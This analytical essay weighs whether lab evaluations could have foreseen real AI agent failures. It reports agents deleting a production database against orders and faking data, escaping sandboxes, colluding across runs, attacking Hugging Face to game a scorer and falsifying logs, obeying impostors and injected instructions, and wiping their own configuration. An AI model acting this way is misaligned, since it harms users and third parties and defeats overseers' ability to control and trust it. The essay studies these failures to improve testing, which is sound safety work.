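A tester can sometimes recreate the effects of a long run without waiting for them. The database HBase splits a table only once the table has grown past a certain size, but Yuan and colleagues point out that a tester can expose faults in splitting by forcing a split. Someone testing an agent could likewise load the memory it had built up over several weeks. This is a good way to reproduce a failure but a less reliable way to find one beforehand, because someone must already have run the agent for those weeks or must guess what its memory would contain.

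Other people are also hard to put into a controlled test. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers could change their approach after each reply from an agent. A fixed script can replay a conversation that worked, but it can't generate new attempts. Testers can have another language model play the user, but their findings then depend partly on whether that model behaves like a real person. When several agents share a chat, as in the AI Village, one agent can also treat another's mistake as information, which a test of a single agent leaves out.

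A failure may also depend on the state of outside systems. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, attribute incidents to a chain of causes that includes how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it worked and its errors of understanding or decision. They give the example of a customer-support agent that looks up people's past orders before advising them. Sometimes a limit on lookups blocks it, and it gives generic advice instead. A test that used a mock order system without the limit would not reproduce this behaviour.

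The same dependence on circumstances can make a known failure hard to reproduce. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators may need records of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning). If a tester can't reproduce a reported failure, the failure may not occur in sandboxes, or the tester may have recreated the wrong circumstances.

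Finally, p in the formula above can change if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real runs but only 0.5% of test runs, 50 test runs of exactly the right scenario have a 22% chance of revealing the failure, instead of 92%. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, more runs of a recognisable test will not help. Evaluation awareness could also cause false alarms, because a model that takes a mock shop for a game may treat its imaginary customers worse than it would treat real ones.

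If an agent repeats its mistake in a sandbox, that resolves many of these doubts for that failure, since neither the artificial setting nor any evaluation awareness prevented it. Wang and colleagues' success rate of 89% therefore supports the premise of appearance, even though they designed each test to bring about a harm they had read about. But they worked from incidents with usable public reports, which are less likely to exist for failures that depend on weeks of memory or on private data.

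### Estimating failures too rare to see

A defender of controlled tests can object that the arithmetic so far is too pessimistic, because it assumes that testers learn only from runs that fail. Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare behaviour from far fewer runs than they would need to see it by chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. They estimate this probability for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores should roughly follow a straight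 line:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a much larger n. This forecasts the score of the worst query among, say, 90,000, even if no test query produced the behaviour.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the worst query in this part of the study, including those from smaller test sets, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to show a developer whether to expect a problem once a month or once a century.

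Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different standing instructions from developers would lead a Claude model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Their forecasts of the worst case for each question were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The model answered two-option multiple-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledge that its answers might not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

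Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the same kind of probability for a single query with less computation. They first showed how much a single test can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five small or medium-sized models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and complied at least once with 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. The larger test took more than three million answers for one model.

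To use less compute, they alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.20 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

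Angell and colleagues could use this method to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Someone taking 500 samples from the unaltered model would have a 5% chance of seeing such a failure. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for less sinister behaviour, including two models' tendency to make things up in reply to harmless but leading questions.

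These results weaken any defence that a failure was too rare to test for, but someone still has to choose what to test. Both methods require the behaviour to be named in advance so that a program can recognise it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Angell and colleagues need access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have for leading commercial models, and they rely on another model to judge each answer. They tested single replies from models that do not reason step by step before answering, not agents on long jobs.

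Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rewording raised the estimated chance that Qwen2.5-7B would comply from zero to 14%. A tester who had measured only the original wording would have concluded that there was no risk, even with the best statistical method available.

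They then used estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewrites at random, and each request had 25, so almost every request must have had versions in both groups. The result shows that testers can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for kinds of requests nobody has thought of.

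How much such methods would help the invented developer depends on how often the seemingly safe scenarios fail. In the example, one scenario triggered the failure and the other 1,999 never did, so a random sample of 100 would almost always show no failures and give the developer no trend to extrapolate. If many of the other scenarios produced the failure once in 10,000 runs, a developer could detect those small risks and infer that the untested scenarios probably included a riskier one. Agents' failures may follow either pattern, and neither paper tested agents in a way that would show which.

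A developer who set out to measure how often an agent enters false details on forms might well have caught the App Store failure this way. The test would still have needed forms that asked for something the agent did not know, and a judge able to tell that the phone number was invented, which may not be clear from the number alone.

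## Field failures that had been tested for or predicted in writing

Experts who have heard about a failure can't reliably say how highly they would have ranked the test that would have caught it. Dated documents are a better guide because later events don't change their wording. If someone had already tested for a failure or described it in print, at least one person had thought of it and others could have read about it.

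### What counts as an earlier finding

Almost any failure can be called old or new, depending on how much detail the description includes. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. In loose terms, a computer system trusted someone it shouldn't have, which is a long-known problem. In full, an agent that had noticed the copied name in one chat channel accepted the same name in a new private channel, and probably nobody had reported exactly that before. Both descriptions are accurate, so a critic can use the first to call the failure old, and a researcher who wants a novel finding can use the second.

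A fair comparison therefore requires choosing the level of detail before looking for precedents. The descriptions below state what the agent did, what prompted it and, where relevant, who could be harmed. They omit names, products and amounts. The example becomes "an agent obeyed an impostor using its owner's name, which harmed the owner". A tester could use that description to build a test that any company's agent could fail.

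Earlier findings then fall into four grades:

| Grade | What someone had published before the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | A name for the general kind of failure |
| 2 | An account of the mechanism, meaning how the failure comes about |
| 3 | A test with comparable tools in which the failure occurred |
| 4 | A test in a comparable setting, on the same model or its predecessor, with a rate or probability |

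The grades bear on different premises of the laboratory claim. Grades 1 and 2 make it more likely that someone would have chosen the right test. Grade 3 is direct evidence that the failure can appear in a test. Grade 4 also helps a tester estimate the cost of testing, because the known failure rate can be used to work out roughly how many runs are needed. Even grade 4 evidence does not show whether the developer would have acted on the result.

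An earlier finding counts only if it predates the failure itself, which may have happened months before anyone reported it. For example, the oddest episode in Project Vend began on 31 March 2025 and Anthropic described it in June, so a paper from May would not count.

Warnings that did not come true have to count as well. Suppose that 110 kinds of failure are possible and ten of them later occur. One list of warnings includes nine of those ten, but also 80 of the 100 that never occur. A shorter list includes five of the ten and five of the 100. The long list has more hits, but only 9 of its 89 warnings come true. That is about 10%, hardly better than picking kinds of failure at random. Half of the short list's warnings come true, so a developer with money for ten tests would do much better with the short list.

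The grades below are new judgments, not the original researchers'. They were made with knowledge of each outcome, so hindsight bias can affect them too.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The closest match between a controlled evaluation and a later field failure comes from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company that ran both the test and the field deployment. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which the company's two founders published in February 2025, had AI agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, emailed suppliers, ordered stock and set prices. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought based on price, day of the week, season and weather. Nine models had five runs each, and most runs took five to ten hours.

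Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the same task. But it made money in only three of its five runs. In the shortest, it assumed that an order had arrived when it had not, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. (The emails went nowhere, because the whole world of the test was simulated.)

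By the end of March, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next version of the model, running the real shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money. These are the main failures that Anthropic reported, with the closest earlier finding for each:

| Failure in the real shop | Closest earlier finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Treated an imagined problem as real and sent alarmed emails to people in authority | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails to the FBI in the simulation | 4 |
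| Set prices too low, sometimes below cost | Another company's model set its prices too low in the simulation | 3 |
| Gave discounts and free goods to customers who pressed for them | The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that "sold" a truck for a dollar in 2023 | 2 |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Language models' well-known habit of making things up | 1 |
| Claimed to be a person who could deliver goods himself | None | None |

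The grade of 4 depends heavily on how the failure is described. On 31 March the agent made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would bring their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulation had produced imagined emergencies and urgent emails, but not an agent's belief that it was human. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off.

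One of the five runs ended with emails to the FBI, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Agents that derailed in the simulation also seldom recovered, whereas the real shop's agent was back to normal after about a day, once it came to treat the episode as an April Fool's joke.

Vending-Bench could not have shown the discounts because it simulated customers with a formula, so nobody could ask the agent for anything. In the real shop, employees haggled with the agent on Slack and got discount codes, lower prices and, in one case, a free tungsten cube. A tester could have added talkative customers to the simulation, and the published case of the truck offered for a dollar was a reason to do so. The critic can fairly say that a better simulation would probably have caught this failure.

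The average score would have misled anyone who relied on it. The older model had more than quadrupled its money in the simulation, which suggested that the newer one would make a profit in the shop. The useful warning was in the logs of the bad runs, which Backlund and Petersson had read and quoted at length. Open-world experiments rely on this kind of close reading, but these logs came from a controlled evaluation.

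In its report on the shop, Anthropic itself named Vending-Bench as the earlier test and called the real shop "a logical next step". The people who ran the shop therefore knew the relevant results.

By the second phase of the project, Anthropic's staff knew from the first that the agent gave away too much, so they added a second agent as its chief executive. According to Anthropic, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the new manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The change therefore moved part of the loss to refunds and credits.

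The agents also failed in new ways. They nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. One offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Someone running a simulated vending machine would hardly have thought to test whether agents knew the law on onion contracts, but they could have tested whether agents check the law in general before signing contracts.

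In the second phase, the two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". This oddity had a better precedent. Anthropic noted that it resembled a "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described in the system card, or safety report, for Claude 4. The shop was using a version of Claude 4.

Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, described later businesses that Andon Labs handed over to agents, including a cafe in Stockholm and several radio stations. In the cafe, Google's Gemini model agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. This failure rates at least a 3, since it had already occurred with another company's model.

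At one of the radio stations, Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches because a listener asked for it. Andon Labs then copied the station's whole history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. This shows that a failure can be reproduced even when it follows months of context. The test came after the broadcast, so it does not count as an earlier finding for this failure, but it would if another station's agent later did the same.

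### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's AI agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (quoted in The Stack). The agent told him he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry describes the data loss as permanent, which Fortune's account contradicts.

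ToolEmu, a test that Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, is the obvious candidate for having found these failures earlier. It uses a language model to imitate the responses of software tools, so a tester can watch an agent take a dangerous action without connecting it to anything real. According to Shapira and colleagues, this lets testers quickly explore the hazards of tool use and the failures that arise when a user's instructions omit something important. However, the imitated tools may not behave like real ones.

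ToolEmu deserves a 3 if the failure is described as "an agent used a tool destructively". But ToolEmu was built around incomplete instructions, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. If the failure is described as "an agent destroyed data in spite of an explicit instruction to leave it alone", ToolEmu supports a 1 or perhaps a 2. The agent's false statement about restoring the data also gets a 1. People already knew that language models make things up, but a tester watching for deletions might not have checked what the agent said afterwards.

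Researchers have made such tests more realistic since 2023. OpenAgentSafety, which appeared in the same month as the deletion, runs agents on more than 350 tasks in sealed environments with real command lines, file systems and browsers. It scores both attempted and successful harm. It is much closer to Replit's product than ToolEmu was, but it arrived too late to give Replit much warning.

The company's response suggests that a simpler check might have been enough. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a 20 July post quoted by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating the database developers experiment on from the one customers use. An agent working in development then cannot delete live data, however it behaves.

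Inspecting the system would have shown whether the agent could reach the live database, so nobody needed to predict how the agent would behave. This supports the critic's view that the damage was easy to prevent, but that is different from claiming that a laboratory test would have caught the problem, because the inspection would have revealed the agent's access rather than its bad behavior. A sandboxed test might even have missed the problem if the testers had separated the test and live databases as a precaution.

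### Hidden instructions and a public attack

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider can take control of an application built on a language model by placing instructions in material the application reads, such as a web page or a document. This attack, known as indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a structural feature of such systems, not a bug that a developer can fix.

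Three years later, one of their own cases followed the same pattern. A researcher persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with him for a chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. He later added rules telling the agent to act against other people. The agent refused about half the time at first, but it complied every time after he reworded the rules. It removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

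In the paper that reported the case, Shapira and colleagues connected it to Greshake's work. They also cited 2025 research by Schmotz and colleagues, which showed that the files agents load to learn new skills can carry hidden instructions. The case therefore deserves a 3. The field experiment added two findings to this earlier work. The link stayed in the agent's memory from one session to the next, and the agent passed it on to another agent without being asked.

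The remaining pair is harder to grade. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that placed models in simulated companies. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, models with access to sensitive information sometimes acted harmfully, as a disloyal employee might, when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs.

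Both the test and the incident involve an agent that acted against a person, which is enough for a 1. A 2 requires the same mechanism, so it depends on whether the agent wrote the attack because the maintainer was blocking its goal. Even if it did, the settings differ, since the test used a simulated office with confidential files and the incident took place in a public software project, where anyone could read what the agent wrote. A critic who says that laboratory tests had already shown "this" should specify which part they had shown.

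### Every case in *Agents of Chaos*

Famous pairs like these make a poor sample because people remember them for how well or how badly the two halves match. It is fairer to grade every case in a single study. *Agents of Chaos* is suitable because it describes eleven numbered cases and discusses a lot of earlier work. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2026 with four agents built on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Case 9 is a success in which two agents solved a problem together, which leaves ten failures.

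The precedents in the table are ones that Shapira and colleagues cite.

| Case | What happened | Closest earlier work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret | Formal research on unwanted side effects, 2020 | 2 |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and handed over emails for people who were not their owners | An analysis of agents' lack of loyalty, 2025 | 2 |
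| 3 | An agent refused to reveal an identity number, then passed on the email containing it | Research on how poorly models judge what to share with whom | 2 |
| 4 | Agents kept replying to each other and left programs running indefinitely | Tests that drove agents into endless loops, 2025 | 3 |
| 5 | A stranger used up the storage on an owner's server through ordinary requests and emails | An industry list of common weaknesses, 2025 | 1 |
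| 6 | An agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects broke off without explanation | Tests of which subjects models avoid, May 2025 | 3 |
| 7 | An agent made larger and larger concessions to someone who made it apologise | Simulations of risks that emerge over many messages | 1 |
| 8 | An agent obeyed an impostor who was using its owner's name | Research on prompt injection, 2022 and 2023 | 2 |
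| 9 | Two agents worked out how to download a paper | Not a failure | None |
| 10 | An agent followed harmful rules that a stranger had added to a shared document | Tests of hidden instructions, 2023 and 2025 | 3 |
| 11 | An agent spread a false accusation on an impostor's orders | None cited for this behaviour | None |

Nine of the ten failures reach at least grade 1, seven reach at least grade 2, and three reach grade 3. None reaches grade 4, because none of the cited tests, as the paper describes them, measured a rate for these models or their predecessors in a comparable setting.

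Several of these grades could reasonably be different. Case 6 gets a 3 because the failure hardly involves tools, which makes a test that only questions a model comparable. The earlier test comes from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, by Rager and colleagues, and the agent's first unexplained error came while it was answering a question about Rager's work. But that paper studied models that avoid a subject, whereas in case 6 the provider's service cut replies off with an "unknown error", so a strict grader would give it a 2.

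Cases 2 and 3 could be graded higher. OpenAgentSafety tested agents with messaging tools and several users, some of them hostile. If an outsider asked for the owner's private mail in any of its tasks, and agents complied, both cases would deserve a 3. Depending on these choices, between two and five of the ten failures reach grade 3.

Relying on the researchers' own citations also has a drawback, because they chose those citations after seeing the failures and may have missed relevant earlier work. For case 11, one could point to the AI Village, whose agents had emailed invented claims to strangers in 2025. That might justify a 1, although those agents were not acting for an impostor or accusing anyone.

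Case 4 has the strongest evidence of the ten. Zhang and colleagues had made agents repeat actions endlessly with more than 80% success, and Cemri and colleagues had found circular conversations in seven multi-agent systems. What happened in 2026 did not fully match either result. Two agents told to respond to each other did so for about an hour and then stopped on their own. The more lasting problem began when one agent, asked to watch a file for changes, started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete.

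During another attempt to produce a loop, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Shapira and colleagues say that no common evaluations exist for situations that arise only when agents talk to one another. So although the case earns a 3, one of its most striking details has no precedent among the tests they cite.

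Case 5 is less clearly an agent failure. The agents did create a growing file of their conversations with a stranger without telling the owner. But ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled the mail server, and that might have happened with no agent present. An ordinary test of the server's storage limit would have revealed the problem.

### How much a general warning is worth

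The industry list mentioned under case 5 is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security organisation, and sets out ten categories of common weaknesses in applications built on language models. Shapira and colleagues found that five of the ten categories matched their failures. By their matching, these general warnings cover seven of the ten failures, all except cases 6, 7 and 11.

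That is good coverage for a short list, so a developer in February 2026 could not plausibly call most of these failures unimaginable. But the categories are broad. "Excessive agency", for example, covers both the disabled email program and the endless background programs, and a developer who read that phrase would still have had to invent the tests. Half the categories matched no failure in the experiment, even though its participants were trying to break things, but two weeks with six agents is too short a trial to call those warnings false.

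The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, gave a more specific warning. Their security advice is that the agents are not meant for use by several people and that untrusted people should not be able to message them directly. The researchers deliberately disregarded this advice, and most of the failures began with a message from someone who was not the owner. The paper's description of the software cites version 2026.2.9 of the documentation, which suggests a date of 9 February, a week after the experiment began. Under the date rule, the advice counts as a grade 1 warning for most of the failures if an earlier version also contained it. Otherwise, it cannot count for failures from the first week.

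How the researchers chose their cases affects the grades in both directions. They excluded weaknesses already well known in language models, such as making things up in conversation, which makes the sample look newer than a random collection of agent failures would. But nearly every case began with a stated objective, such as testing whether an agent would protect sensitive information, so someone had thought of the general kind of failure before it occurred, even if the only evidence of this is a paper written afterwards.

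Case 1 is the clearest exception. The researcher wanted to know whether an agent would reveal a stranger's secret to its owner. Instead, after twice asking the stranger for approval, the agent wiped its own email setup to hide the secret. The owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website, so the agent had destroyed a useful tool without hiding the secret. A controlled evaluation with the same objective might have recorded only whether the agent told the owner, not the state of the email program.

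### Warnings that did not come true

The paper also describes five attempts that did not produce the failure the researchers expected. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to spread hidden instructions to other agents, using false notices, images and invented system settings. The agent kept refusing across more than 14 variations of one approach. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails. When someone claimed to be an owner whose accounts had been stolen, two agents rejected the story, but they checked it by asking one of the supposedly stolen accounts whether it was genuine.

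These results count against treating "agents obey hidden instructions" as a forecast. The warning was right in case 10 and wrong in the attempt just described, and a developer could not have predicted either outcome from a general statement of the problem. Shapira and colleagues say that they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the paper's ten failures and five unsuccessful attempts do not mean that such warnings come true two times out of three.

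Vending-Bench's record is similarly mixed. In its most common failure, an agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date, when they might come later that day. Anthropic's account of the real shop doesn't mention this mistake. In the simulation, agents also sent a supplier legal threats with a one-second deadline, and one agent forgot how to use its tools for about 1,300 messages. Neither failure occurred in the office shop. A developer who had prepared for every failure in the paper would have spent most of that effort on problems that did not occur.

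More recent versions of the simulation have produced a warning that has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. According to Petersson, agents running competing vending machines fixed prices together, and one invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better deal, though nobody had asked them to cheat. He expects such behaviour to happen many times in the real world. The failures he reports from the company's own cafe, shop and radio stations are different, such as poor pricing and careless spending, possibly because a single cafe has no rival agents to fix prices with.

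Evaluation awareness may also have made the agents behave worse. In one run, Anthropic's model Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty product because the customer was simulated and could not suffer. If evaluation awareness also caused the cheating, this warning may be a false alarm.

### Tests that the agents would have passed

A general warning can lead a developer to run a test, but the test may not find anything. In case 8, the known risk was that an agent would mistake someone else for its owner. The natural test is to copy the owner's display name and ask for something that only the owner may have. A researcher did this, and the agent passed because it checked the account number behind the name. It failed only when the researcher opened a new private channel, where it had no memory of its earlier suspicion. The agent then deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave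 the impostor administrative control. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this weakness.

In case 3, the agent refused when asked directly for the identity number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. It would have scored perfectly on a controlled evaluation made up of direct requests for private data. In case 10, a tester who tried only one wording of the harmful rules would have had about an even chance of seeing the agent refuse.

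In these three cases, a developer who had read the earlier research and run the most obvious test once could easily have concluded that the agent was safe. A more persistent tester would probably have done better. The variations that exposed the weakness were fairly ordinary, and tools such as Petri, released in 2025, make it easier to try dozens of them by using one AI system to probe another over many exchanges. Whether a developer would have found the weakness depends on how many versions they would have tried after the agent passed the first few.

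## Field failures reported as unexpected, and warnings that were not acted on

Developers sometimes say that they tested a model and the tests missed a failure. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it produced "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access, built evaluations from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately, then restored access.

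One failure happened when an AI agent attempted a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the agent followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a way past the sandbox's restrictions, found one and published its entry. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly.

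The comparison with earlier models supports the word "novel", but only in a limited sense. A tester could easily have thought of giving an agent two conflicting instructions and watching whether it broke a rule to follow the wrong one. The earlier models would have passed, however, and the tester might reasonably have dropped the test. The useful precaution would have been to repeat on the new model the tests that its predecessors had passed. OpenAI also calls the contest an internal evaluation, so a failure that its safety tests had missed turned up in a test meant to measure skill at training models.

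The failures were probably reproducible, because OpenAI could build tests from them afterwards. OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in use. That would mean the tests measured something that mattered outside the laboratory, but OpenAI gives no figures. To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. People who know that a command did nothing may rate it as less severe than people who see only the command.

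This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which does not describe the evaluations it had run beforehand. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close those evaluations came to revealing the failures or how hard anyone had looked. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited use and watch it closely. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI after more than three years, sees the same practice as fixing problems only when they emerge. Both sides accept that OpenAI learned of problems from use, but they disagree about how many it could have anticipated, which the July post does not settle.

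### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The post had said that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access, but that referred to staff use of the long-running model, where OpenAI had added a safeguard after an earlier failure. The attack came from cybersecurity evaluations. According to a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those evaluations.

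The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the agents' actions from about 1,300 logs. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

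OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had a task that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally made impossible, because the weakness the agents were supposed to use could not produce the required attack.

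Within hours the agents could generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent the next days trying to deceive this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked. OpenAI had never implemented it, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

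This matters for the laboratory claim because different explanations of the attack suggest different tests. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. If that was their motive, the obvious test is to leave an answer key poorly secured and see whether agents take it, and many testers would think of that. If Wijk and colleagues are right, a tester would have had to anticipate that agents that already had the answers would attack another company because of a false belief about how OpenAI would mark them.

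Finding the attack by chance takes many agents. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a message board. A test with 50 agents would show this about 1% of the time, while a run of 20,000 would show it about 98% of the time. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer, so a test with small reasoning budgets would have understated the problem.

Anyone who already suspects the problem could run a much simpler test by planting a few messages where agents will come across them and watching how the agents respond. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, so a handful of agents might be enough to show the tendency. Few people would have had a reason to run this test before anyone had seen agents leave each other messages, but OpenAI staff had one from late May, when some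 of them saw agents doing it.

The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed with them on seven questions and could redact anything that was not public, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The logs were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. This matters for the premise of response because a test can record all the necessary evidence in logs that are too expensive to read closely.

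### What was on record before July

Two months before the attack, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of misbehaviour by AI agents inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta supplied their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to hide what they had done. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes the report's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

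Of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's safety reports, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had counted more than 100 solutions as cheating. The public cases depend on what companies noticed and chose to report. The list therefore shows that such incidents happen, but not how often. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR keeps adding to the list, so some entries may be later than May. The general categories can be dated more securely, because METR's progress report for June gave breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet as examples of "overreach", and erasing evidence as an example of deception (METR, 2026).

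| Part of the attack | Public record before it began |
|---|---|
| Agents cheated on tasks they could not solve | METR had found this routinely on its hardest tasks |
| They left their sandboxes and used access that nobody had given them | METR had documented sandbox escapes and agents raising their own privileges |
| They tried to hide what they had done | 25 of METR's 44 incidents combined overreach with deception, but no agent had effectively erased the evidence |
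| Agents in separate runs organised themselves | A general warning about "collusion" |
| Hundreds of them attacked an outside company | No known case, according to OpenAI |

The warning about collusion comes from METR's May report, as summarised in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article from an advocacy group. The article also quotes METR's warning that agents' means, motive and opportunity for acting outside their developers' control "could all significantly increase" in the coming months. On the four grades used for earlier findings, the cheating and the sandbox escapes would get a 3 and the organised attack at most a 1.

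Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, has described how little the general warning prepared her for the event. She wrote afterwards that she had got five things badly wrong when she began. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answer keys. She had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to work so hard at falsifying their logs.

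She wrote her list after learning the facts, so it isn't a forecast, and she included only what she had got wrong. OpenAI had also announced the attack before the investigation started, so she had been guessing at the details of something she knew had happened. But hindsight bias tends to make findings seem less surprising, so an expert's admission of surprise is fairly good evidence that the scale and the cooperation were not obvious, even to a specialist who had already heard about the break-in.

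The critic can fairly reply that OpenAI could have prevented the harm by expecting agents with impossible tasks to cheat and leave their sandboxes, which METR had already reported. It didn't need to foresee that 1,200 agents would cooperate. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Dropping those 198 tasks might have removed most of the agents' motive to cheat.

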